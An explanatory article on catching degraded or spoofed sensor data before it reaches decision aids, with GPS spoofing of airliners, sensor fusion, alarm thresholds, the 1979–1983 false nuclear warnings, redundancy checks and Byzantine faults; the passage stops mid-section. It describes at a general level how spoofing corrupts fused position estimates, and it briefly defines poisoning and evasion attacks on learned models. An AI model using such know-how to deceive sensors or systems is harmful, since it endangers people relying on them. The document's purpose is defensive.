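# Detecting degraded or spoofed inputs before they reach AI decision-support systems

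## What can go wrong with data before a decision aid uses it?

A decision aid is software that turns data into an assessment or a recommendation for a person who decides. Examples include the cockpit computer that sounds a "Pull up" warning when an airliner is flying towards a hillside, software that counts incoming missiles for a military commander, and a program that suggests to a grid operator which power line has failed. All of them work from measurements and can give bad advice, often with no outward sign, when those measurements are wrong. Detecting degraded or spoofed input means catching wrong measurements before the aid uses them.

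Degraded input is data made wrong or less accurate by wear, damage, weather, interference or a processing fault, without any intent to deceive. Spoofed input is false data or signals that somebody has made to pass as genuine. Adversarial input is data that somebody has altered so that a learned model misreads it. These inputs are hard to catch because a genuine anomaly, meaning a correct report of a rare or unprecedented event, can look as odd as a forgery. A check strict enough to stop every forgery will eventually discard an important true report.

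Bad satellite signals have become routine in civil aviation, which makes it a good place to study the problem. *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026), a Boeing presentation on radio interference with satellite navigation, covers 886 Boeing 777s and 787s that carry a GPS event monitor. Between June 2024 and May 2025, these aircraft made 305,510 flights and logged GPS trouble on 90,532 of them, about 30%. Of the flights with trouble, 72% lost the signal, 19% showed a position error and 9% showed a wrong date or time. So roughly one flight in eighteen had a wrong position, which is more dangerous than a missing one. Because these are long-haul aircraft, 30% is probably too high for aviation as a whole. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, gives a provisional rate of 57.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights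 in 2025, up from 28.1 in 2021.

### The path of one position reading

Take an airliner over the eastern Mediterranean at night, and follow its position from the sky to the cockpit warning.

The reading starts as radio signals from navigation satellites, each of which broadcasts the time. The receiver works out how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies that delay by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. With four or more distances, it can solve for its position and its own clock error. An error of one microsecond in the delay makes the distance wrong by 300 metres.

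Satellite navigation signals are weak. Jamming drowns them in noise, and a solar storm can have much the same effect. Buildings can reflect them, and a disturbed upper atmosphere can bend them. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeits. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), from the air traffic services industry body, notes that avionics generally detect jamming and often alert the crew. Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver keeps producing a position. The civil signal formats are public, and according to a briefing by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, most devices "blindly" accept any signal in the right format.

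A false value can enter through any part of a sensor. *SoK*, a survey of sensor weaknesses by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), divides a modern sensor into four parts: a transducer, which turns a physical stimulus into an electrical signal; circuits that amplify, filter and digitise the signal; a communication interface; and a power supply. The stimulus a sensor is built to measure may be too strong, as when bright light saturates an optical sensor. A different kind of stimulus can also produce a false reading. For example, sound at the right pitch can shake the tiny moving parts of a gyroscope until the output shows a rotation that never happened.

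Sensors also degrade gradually as they age. In *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors*, Wright (2024) lists heat, corrosion, mechanical wear and calibration drift among the causes, and notes that built-in tests tend to miss a degraded sensor. The tests look for outright failure, and a degraded sensor still works.

A satellite navigation receiver can also stay wrong after the interference stops, because it stores orbital data for each satellite and may keep using data that a spoofer supplied. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), which reprints FAA guidance for pilots, warns that the effects of spoofing can be delayed and can continue after the spoofing ends. IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from the pilots' federation, adds that the effects may appear on a later flight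 of the same aircraft.

The position travels from the receiver over data lines to other onboard computers and by radio to the ground. The radio link, ADS-B, broadcasts the aircraft's satellite-derived position to controllers and other aircraft. If that position is spoofed, a working transponder will still broadcast it. Attackers can also interfere with the messages themselves. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) describes transmitters that cancel an ADS-B message, overwrite part of it or inject messages for an aircraft that does not exist.

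Controllers therefore want a source of position data that does not rely on the aircraft's own report. *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025) describes one such source, multilateration, in which several ground stations record when the same transmission arrives and a central station uses those times to compute the aircraft's position. Radar is another, and the FAA (2026) is keeping its primary and secondary radars as a backup for GPS disruptions.

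Software then converts, time-stamps and filters the reading, which can turn a correct measurement into a wrong one. A processing fault can also create a false reading without any measurement. In 1980, a failed computer chip caused American warning displays to show missiles that no sensor had detected. Attackers can falsify readings deliberately. In Wright's account, the Stuxnet virus changed the signals from centrifuges so that their readings looked normal while the machines tore themselves apart. The clock on an airliner is also a weak point because many functions use the system time and date without cross-checking them, as Murphy's diagram of the aircraft shows.

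The next step is sensor fusion, which means combining several measurements into one estimate that should be better than any of them alone. A simple version is a weighted average in which the more accurate source counts for more. For two independent measurements x₁ and x₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the estimate is

x̂ = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

The airliner's inertial reference system tracks position by adding up measured accelerations and rotations from a known starting point. Suppose it has drifted to a typical error of 1,000 metres, while the satellite position is normally accurate to 10 metres. The satellite position then gets 99.99% of the weight when the two are combined. That weighting is normally right, but if a spoofer moves the satellite position 5,000 metres east, the fused position moves 4,999.5 metres east. The inertial reading has almost no effect on the result,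 even though it is much closer to the true position.

Real navigation computers are more elaborate, but some share the weakness. IFALPA describes designs that give precedence to satellite data even while the inertial and radio positions remain valid. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) notes that a backup inertial system which takes periodic updates from GPS will absorb the false position. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause corrupts several supposedly independent sources. Several of the aircraft's systems compare sources, but Murphy says that engineers designed those comparisons for signal failures and that nobody has quantified how well they work against spoofing.

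Sensor fusion stops some attacks, since an object that vanishes from one sensor's data may still show up in another's. It is hard to say how many it stops. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on the sensors of autonomous vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that researchers had evaluated only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with fusion.

The path ends at the decision aid, here the terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. According to IFALPA, its predictive modes use the raw satellite position, so a good check in the navigation computer would not protect them. With a false position, the system may call "Pull up" over open sea or fail to warn of a mountain ahead.

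Many other aids contain a learned model, which is built from examples rather than from rules written by engineers. A training algorithm takes many examples, usually with the right answers attached, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. The finished model applies the same numbers to new data. Random noise often does such a model little harm, as Xiao and colleagues observe, so an attacker usually has to tailor the input to the model's particular weaknesses.

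NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attacks by when they happen. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data or the model in advance, while an evasion attack alters an input to the finished model. Input checks examine data at the time of use, so they cannot repair a poisoned model, which may give wrong results even when the data is good.

### Four explanations for one strange reading

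Suppose that on the approach to an airport the satellite position lies 150 metres east of the planned track. What has happened?

An aircraft's reported position may be off its approach path for several reasons. The aircraft may really be there, pushed sideways by a gust stronger than any recorded on that approach. That would be a genuine anomaly, and the worst reading to discard. Or the aircraft may be on track with all its equipment working, but a disturbed upper atmosphere or a reflection has distorted the signals. This is a harmless natural look-alike, an ordinary effect that produces the same data as a worrying event. A receiver fault or deception could also shift the position by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues describe "carry-off" spoofing, in which a counterfeit signal gradually overpowers the real one and shifts the reported position without a jump.

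The reading fits all four because it is a single number with several possible contributions:

reading = true position + natural disturbance + fault + injected error.

A checker who has only the left-hand side cannot solve for the four unknowns, and more than one may be present. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as how the deviation grew, whether other instruments share it, or what the computer logs contain. Attackers deliberately make this harder. *Power Interpretable Causal ODE Networks* (2026), on anomalies in power grids, notes that attacks often resemble normal variation or are masked by sensor noise, while a drifting sensor may change too slowly to trigger any alarm.

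It can be hard to tell why a sensor reading has deviated. In *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026) simulated four oil wells with 15 instruments and trained a classifier to label each deviation as normal, fault, environment or attack. The classifier relied mainly on the differences between the readings and a physical model of the wells. It raised an alarm for every attack, typically 1.7 hours after the attack began, but correctly labelled only 42% of attacks at the alarm and 73% six hours later. Faults took longer to detect, typically 7.3 hours, and the classifier correctly labelled 74% of the detected faults at the alarm.

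Part of the confusion came from the simulator, which by design makes a single drifting sensor statistically similar to a single sensor under slow attack. That seems to represent the problem fairly, but it means the percentages would not apply to a real oilfield. The simulated task was also easier than the one the airliner's crew faced, because it included routine changes such as short shut-ins but had no class for unprecedented real events.

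Identifying the cause of bad data matters because each cause calls for a different response. A worn sensor needs maintenance, weather effects need compensation, and an attack requires isolating whatever the attacker has reached. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* that grid operators who mistake an attack for a fault often respond badly and leave the system more vulnerable.

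### Where to set the threshold

Most checks measure how unusual a reading is and reject it if the result is above a limit. A common measure is the residual, the difference between the reading and the value that a model or the other measurements predict.

A check on input data can fail by rejecting a correct input (a false rejection) or by accepting a bad one (a missed detection). A false alarm comes from the decision aid rather than the check, and warns of an event that did not occur. Missing a spoofed position may cause a false "Pull up" warning or suppress a real one. IFALPA fears that a pilot who has had a false alarm may later disregard a similar but real warning.

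To see how the limit matters, suppose the residuals of good position readings form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 100 metres, and a spoofer shifts the whole curve 300 metres east.

| Reject if the eastward residual exceeds | False rejections per 1,000 good readings | Missed detections per 1,000 spoofed readings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 159 | 23 |
| 150 m | 67 | 67 |
| 200 m | 23 | 159 |
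| 300 m | 1 | 500 |

Moving the limit makes one kind of error less common and the other more common. To reduce both, the checker has to reduce the overlap between the two curves by using a better instrument, another source or more time. Averaging four readings with independent errors halves the scatter, and at a limit of 150 metres both error rates then fall to about 1 in 1,000. However, taking more readings causes delay, and real measurement errors are seldom fully independent.

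When a check predicts readings from a model of normal behaviour, a real but unusual event produces a large residual, just as bad data do. The check is therefore most likely to discard true reports on days when something extraordinary happens. The share of rejected readings that are actually bad also depends on how common bad readings are overall.

An alarm limit that suits one site may fail at another. Aljumaily and colleagues set theirs to allow 0.05 false alarms a day on normal data, and it produced 0.027 a day at the original site. At a second simulated site, with a warmer climate and noisier instruments, the same settings produced 0.55 a day. Refitting the physical model to 60 stretches of normal data from the second site reduced the rate to 0.036.

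### Detecting, identifying and recovering

Suppose the airliner's check has raised an alert because the satellite and inertial positions are too far apart. This is detection, which establishes only that something is wrong. Identification means finding out which source is wrong, and the gap alone does not show that. A distance measurement from a radio beacon might show it by agreeing with only one of the two positions, provided that the same cause has not corrupted both the measurement and the position it agrees with. The crew can identify the bad source without knowing whether it is faulty or under attack, a question that matters more to the engineers who have to fix it.

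Recovery means getting back to a value the aid can use. The navigation computer may drop the satellite position and continue on inertial and radio data, but this is less accurate, and the inertial error grows every hour. According to the FAA's briefing, however, there may be no way to deselect an erroneous signal.

GPS receivers do not always recover from interference before the aircraft lands. In Murphy's data, 92% of flights with GPS trouble recovered before landing, but the recovery rate was 77% for date and time errors and only 45% for one type of receiver. Murphy warns against ranking the receivers by these rates because they were exposed to different interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that recovery took more than 30 minutes in a significant number of cases. Some receivers do not recover by themselves, so IFALPA asks crews to record any suspected interference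 in the technical log so that engineers can reset the equipment on the ground.

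## What caused the false missile warnings of 1979 to 1983, and what exposed them?

Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems gave several false reports of nuclear attack. The bad data entered at a different point each time: a radar, a test program, a communications chip and, probably, a satellite's view of sunlit clouds. The American alarms worried people most, and declassified papers show how officers recognized them as false.

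### How the United States checked a warning

After the false alarms of June 1980, a Senate committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate the American warning system. According to their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, received data from every warning sensor, analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a reserve centre in Maryland.

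Satellites gave the first warning by detecting the infrared glow of a missile's exhaust, and radars then tracked the missile itself. Confirming an event with sensors that rely on different physical effects is called dual phenomenology. An effect that fools one kind of sensor usually won't fool the other. Sunlight on a cloud can look like hot exhaust to an infrared sensor, but it gives no radar echo of an object climbing into space. A dead rocket stage gives a radar echo but has no burning engine for a satellite to detect.

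Waiting for a second sensor to confirm a warning takes time, however. A Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and according to Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, the northern radars would detect it about halfway through the flight. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast left much less time.

The satellites and the newer coastal radars also sent their data directly to all four command posts, so duty officers at SAC and the Pentagon could compare a display of that data with a display of NORAD's analysis. Data from the northern radars that watched for ICBMs reached these officers only through NORAD.

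If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the command posts held a conference by telephone. A missile display conference involved the duty officers. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted them:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
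|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences averaged almost seven a day, and a possible threat came up about every four days. All the routine conferences followed either a physical event that a sensor had picked up or a change in the sensors themselves. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch, so other hot or bright things set them off too. The designers had in effect set a low threshold and left people to sort out the alarms. Computer and communications faults also produced false data. NORAD's staff thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

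### October 1979: one radar with "high confidence"

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser. A West Coast radar had reported a submarine-launched missile due to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) recalled hearing NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the four or five minutes left.

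Strictly, the duty officer should have started a further emergency call to bring in the national security adviser, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it, but the error became clear when no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact passed. Another radar was a sufficient check here, despite being the same type of sensor, because the problem affected only one site.

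The cause is less certain than later summaries suggest. Hart and Goldwater attribute the alarm to a rocket body in low orbit that was about to fall back to Earth, but they do not explain how it was identified as the cause. Two days after the event, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that a falling Soviet object was "less probable", partly because the radar's software should have recognised one. The investigators had not found a malfunction either, and Odom thought the cause might never be known.

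The radar's "high confidence" also deserves some suspicion, because a confidence figure can only compare the explanations that the designers allowed for. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with high confidence, and the object turned out to be a falling space object. Borning recounts that in October 1960 the system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty after a radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should behave.

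The Air Force later replaced the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, with a newer one in California. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, still warned that false launch reports of this kind could happen again, because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers were running test software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulated data somehow got into the live warning display, and the system automatically sent the warning to the other command posts.

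*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes the popular story that somebody loaded the wrong training tape as a distortion. NORAD's commander was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had made the error, and later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed a simulated attack, which NORAD's operators could not immediately distinguish from a real one. Direct sensor data exposed the error. The display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars and satellites were working, and the radars had detected none of the missiles and the satellites had detected no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies within a minute,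 and a threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Robert Gates, a former White House staff member who later ran the CIA, wrote that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was one minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called to say that other sensors showed nothing. Accounts conflict on how quickly people recognized the alarm as false. According to a later National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on its screens that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's account, which was also meant to reassure.

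The remedy was to keep tests away from the live system. Brown told Carter that nobody could now connect the test computer to the live system without coordinating and warning everyone concerned. The Air Force also built a separate test centre, which GAO said cost $16 million. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the accident, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds.

The rules alone did not keep test data out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records two more leaks in March 1980, before the test centre opened. On 5 March a new radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one and reported it to NORAD. On 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent a satellite station's test data as real data. This time staff recognised the errors almost at once. For the second test they had given users 72 hours' notice,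 switched on warning lights and kept a telephone line open throughout, so everyone who received the data already knew that a test could explain it.

A week later the system produced a doubtful warning from genuine data. Soviet submarines launched missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the range of possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought the resulting conference was prudent. It ended after five minutes, when tracking showed the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. A stricter check might have thrown out this genuine anomaly.

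### June 1980: zeros that turned into twos

NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go.

The messages passed through a communications multiplexer, a small computer that put NORAD's results into message form and sent them out. A faulty chip in it began randomly replacing some zeros with 2s, in different parts of the message for different command posts. The command posts therefore received reports of nuclear war from messages meant to test the telephone line, although NORAD's analysis was correct and no sensor had detected anything.

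In binary, the digit 0 is 0000 and the digit 2 is 0010, so a single wrong bit can turn one into the other. According to Borning, the test messages had none of the standard protections against such errors.

The first sign came on 28 May. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the reserve centre's briefly showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, later pieced together what followed from declassified documents on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. The first serious alarm, on 3 June, went like this:

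| Eastern time | False data on the displays | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds | |
| 02:27 | | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared | Crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC: 2,020 ICBMs | |
| 02:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
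| 02:39 | Soon afterwards, probably at the Pentagon: 220 ICBMs that have already landed | Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 02:49 | | Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | | NORAD issues a formal "no" |
| 02:57 | | Threat assessment conference ends |
| 02:58 | | SAC ends its alert |

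NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration, hoping that the fault would recur, and on 6 June it did. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the reserve centre's showed 2,020. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. NORAD issued its formal "no" after three and a half minutes, and the missile display conference ended half a minute later, but SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day, apparently by mistake, since the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers contained the alarm below that level. After the false alarm, NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

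#### Three reasons to reject the data

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Air Force staff gave three reasons.

The satellites and coastal radars had detected no missiles. This was the strongest evidence that the warning was false, because their direct lines bypassed the faulty chip. The lack of detections had also exposed the simulated attack in November.

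The numbers made no sense as an attack because they jumped about and did not follow the order in which the sensors should pick up real launches. The fault produced these inconsistencies because it was random. Looking for them would have been of little use in November, when the false data came from a program that imitated a plausible attack.

Different command posts also received different numbers, although NORAD was supposed to send them all the same assessment. The chip altered each outgoing message separately, so comparing the messages revealed the fault. An error in NORAD's analysis would have been a common-cause failure, putting the same false attack on every display.

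#### How a redundancy check catches a changed digit

As one of its repairs, NORAD added parity and cyclic redundancy checks to its messages. Both attach extra bits that the receiver can use to tell whether a message changed on the way.

A parity bit records whether the number of 1s in a group of bits is odd or even. If 0000 turns into 0010, the number of 1s goes from even to odd, and the receiver detects the error. But changing 0 (0000) to 6 (0110) or 9 (1001) flips two bits, which leaves the number of 1s even, so a parity bit for that digit would not reveal the change.

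A cyclic redundancy check misses fewer errors. The sender treats the message as a binary number, divides it by a number agreed in advance, and attaches the remainder. The receiver does the same division and compares the remainders. The division uses arithmetic without carrying or borrowing, which is easy to do in a circuit.

Take a toy message, 10000, made up of a start marker (1) and the digit zero (0000), and let the agreed divisor be 1011. The sender first adds three zeros to make room for the remainder, which gives 10000000. The rule is to line up the divisor under the leftmost 1 and flip every bit that stands above a 1 in the divisor, then repeat until only the last three places can contain a 1:

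10000000 → 00110000 → 00011100 → 00001010 → 00000001

The remainder is 001, so the sender transmits 10000 followed by 001. Now suppose that a bad chip changes the zero into a 2, and 10010 arrives instead. The receiver adds three zeros and divides:

10010000 → 00100000 → 00001100 → 00000111

This remainder is 111, but the message came with 001. The mismatch shows that something has changed, so the receiver can discard the message or request it again. With three check bits, about one in eight completely scrambled messages would still pass by chance. With 16 check bits, about one in 65,536 would.

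The check only detects changes made after the sender calculates the remainder. If a faulty chip changes the number of missiles before then, the remainder will match the false number. For the same reason, a redundancy check would not have caught the simulated attack of November 1979, which the system transmitted accurately. It also doesn't stop a forger, who can calculate a matching remainder.

Besides changing the arithmetic, NORAD therefore added programs that traced each message through its preparation to make sure the output matched the input. A new display let NORAD's staff see, for the first time, what the other command posts were receiving. Test messages got their own format, without missile counts, and any message that contained missile counts now set off an alert at NORAD. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber force at any sign of attack, but under most conditions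 now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first.

The new message format was probably the most useful of these changes because it removed the hazard. Test messages no longer contained a missile count that a faulty chip could change into a false warning of attack.

#### Where the accounts differ

Hart and Goldwater wrote a short report within months. Podvig had documents that were still secret in 1980, and his reconstruction is more complicated.

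The main disagreement is about the threat assessment conference at 02:49. The senators explain it as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this "way too generous". NORAD had assessed the data as false nine minutes earlier, so it is unclear why more senior officers were called in. Brown told Carter that the conference included a request for NORAD's assessment, which NORAD had by then given more than once.

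The Senate report and Podvig's timeline also differ on the order of events. According to the Senate report, SAC telephoned NORAD right after the first display and learned that there were no missiles, but still sent its crews to their aircraft. Podvig found no other account that mentions this early call. The report also says that the Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. In Podvig's timeline, it took off three minutes before the formal confirmation, but 11 minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false.

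Podvig also points out that a chip inserting 2s does not quite explain the display of 6 missiles on 6 June or 9,000 on 28 May. The contractor that analysed the failures blamed the chip, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests. The false numbers appeared only on the lines from NORAD, so the place where the bad data entered is well established, but the exact fault is a little less certain.

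### September 1983: sunlight, clouds and five missiles

Podvig (1994) describes a Soviet design that also required two kinds of sensor, satellites and radars working on different physical principles, to report an attack. But the Soviet Union never finished its radar network, so it could not apply this rule strictly and relied more on the satellites. According to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, the satellites entered combat duty only in 1982, after years of spacecraft failures and software problems.

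Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker near Moscow that checked the satellites' warnings. An alarm indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then more, up to a total of five. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

This account comes mainly from Petrov himself, and Podvig sees no reason to doubt it. Podvig's post *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) adds that a semi-official Russian history also mentions a serious false alarm, followed by a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer. That history dates the alarm to July 1983, perhaps in error. Podvig's 2002 article reports a later explanation that the software could not properly handle reflections of the Sun.

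The explanation that sunlight reflecting off clouds caused the alarm is an inference. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, calculated the position of the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, at the moment of the alarm. A line from the satellite through the missile fields at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and on into space would have met the Sun. They supposed that there were high clouds above Malmstrom, which they call a "guess". Near the equinox, such clouds could have reflected bright sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensor. More clouds catching the light would have looked like more launches.

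The failure is odd because the designers had chosen the satellite's position to avoid reflected sunlight. It looked at the missile fields from the side, near the edge of the Earth's disc. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that from this angle a rising missile soon appears against black space, and sunlight reflected from the ground has to cross a long stretch of air. The sensors probably used infrared wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb, so the air would remove most of the reflection. High clouds lie above much of that air, so less of the sunlight they reflect would be absorbed. If the reconstruction is right, the position meant to suppress reflected sunlight had lined up the Sun, the clouds and the sensor. The reconstruction depends on the alarm having occurred in September, since an alignment near the equinox would not explain an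 alarm in July.

Petrov rejected the warning because he knew that the system had flaws and believed that the United States would only start a nuclear war with a massive attack. As Forden and colleagues put it, nobody starts a war with just five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. That cannot have counted for much at first, because real missiles would not yet have come into the radars' view. The satellites were supposed to give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, and Petrov reached a judgement in less than five.

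This judgement about what an enemy would plausibly do was right, but it was a weaker kind of check than the one the Americans had, because it would also have rejected a real attack with five missiles.

In March 1984, according to Podvig's list of launches, the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 1546 into a geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Positioned over the Atlantic, it viewed the American missile fields from a very different direction than the older satellites did. Sunlight was therefore unlikely to reflect towards both the new satellite and an older one at the same moment. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

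Both satellites detected infrared light, so using them together was not dual phenomenology. A second viewing angle helps only against errors that depend on the sensor's position. It would not help if the software that processed both sets of data made the same mistake with each.

Podvig does not think that Petrov averted a nuclear war. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, and at least three command centres above Petrov would have assessed it. In Podvig's view, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible, and would not have launched missiles until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Hendrickx also thinks, in *EKS*, that someone higher up could well have called off the alarm. Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, had earlier been less sure and called the launch arrangements of the time unclear.

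### Did the warning system work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly". The electronics had produced false information, but people recognised it and prevented any irreversible step. Starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution, because aircraft on the ground would have had only minutes to escape, and it did not send them on an attack. Brown had told Carter much the same about November 1979.

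They seem to be right on this narrow point. Nobody came close to launching a missile in June, and the command posts used a good independent source of data. Borning, who is more worried about computers in nuclear command, agrees that the United States was nowhere near launching and gives much of the credit to human judgement.

Podvig objects that the people involved did not use their judgement very well. They could see from the satellites and radars that there was no attack, yet they gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. If the accounts are accurate, Podvig sees no reason for either missile display conference, let alone the threat assessment conference. On 6 June everybody knew that the system was producing false messages, but SAC still sent its crews running to their aircraft. The checklists had no entry for a nonsensical display, and the officers did not feel free to add one.

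Three minutes after the first false display, NORAD reported that the sensors were clear, but the alert lasted 33 minutes, longer than the flight of an ICBM. Some of the delay is defensible, since new false data kept arriving and an officer who dismisses a real attack cannot correct the mistake. These reasons do not explain why the response escalated after NORAD had judged the data false.

Luck also played a part. The chip produced numbers that looked random, and did so when there was no particular crisis. Borning expects officers to be much slower to blame the computer during a war or a confrontation, when each side may also react to the other's precautions. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, asks what would have happened if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, so that the sensors showed real launches alongside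 the false ones. Sagan also thinks that defence officials found it easier to blame a 46-cent chip than the way they had designed the system.

Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false. They questioned whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data introduced into the system beforehand. Podvig sees a danger in preparing for that too, because officers trained to expect such a trick may find it harder to dismiss a display that is simply broken.

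## How can several sensors tolerate one that is faulty or lying?

In 1979 and 1980, American officers identified false warnings by comparing sources, partly by telephone. Flight computers compare their sources many times a second and cannot consult anyone, so engineers have to decide in advance what the computer should do when the sources disagree.

### Voting and mid-value selection

The simplest rule is a majority vote. Three computers do the same calculation, and the system uses any answer that at least two of them give, so one broken computer cannot change the result. To outvote f faulty computers, the system needs 2f + 1 in all, so that the f + 1 good ones are a majority.

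Majority voting works when correct answers match exactly, but measurements rarely do. Three good thermometers in the same tank might read 20.1, 20.2 and 20.4 degrees. Engineers therefore often use mid-value selection, which sorts the readings and takes the middle one. If the second thermometer breaks and reads 500, the middle value is 20.4, which is still a good reading, while the average is about 180. With 2f + 1 sensors, f bad ones cannot move the middle value outside the range of the good readings, because that would take at least f + 1 bad readings all above or all below that range.

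With three sensors, mid-value selection tolerates only one failure. To tolerate a second, designers often add a check that disconnects any input too far from the last selected value and replaces it with a default, such as zero. NASA's *System Agreement Failures*, a collection of cases in which redundant systems disagreed, explains how this check can backfire when several computers each run their own selector.

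Suppose the limit is 0.95 and three working sensors read 5.9, about 5.0 and 4.1. The middle reading fluctuates slightly, and two computers sample it at different moments. One computer gets 5.1, so 4.1 is too far away and the computer replaces it with zero. It then selects 5.1, the middle value of 5.9, 5.1 and 0. The other computer gets 4.9, so it replaces 5.9 with zero and selects 4.1, the middle value of 4.9, 4.1 and 0. The computers disagree even though every component is working, and the disagreement can persist.

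### The Byzantine generals

Voting computers need to start from the same data, or even the good ones will give different answers. A faulty source can send them different data. In June 1980, a faulty chip at NORAD sent different missile counts to different command posts. This was a Byzantine fault, in which a component behaves arbitrarily and may send different data to different receivers. Plain averaging doesn't protect against such faults. *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms*, by Ao, Wang and colleagues, shows that one such source can make the averages of two good computers differ without limit.

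The name comes from a story that Lamport, Shostak and Pease told in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). An army has surrounded a city, and its generals can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends each lieutenant an order to attack or retreat. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The generals need a procedure that guarantees two things:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
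2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

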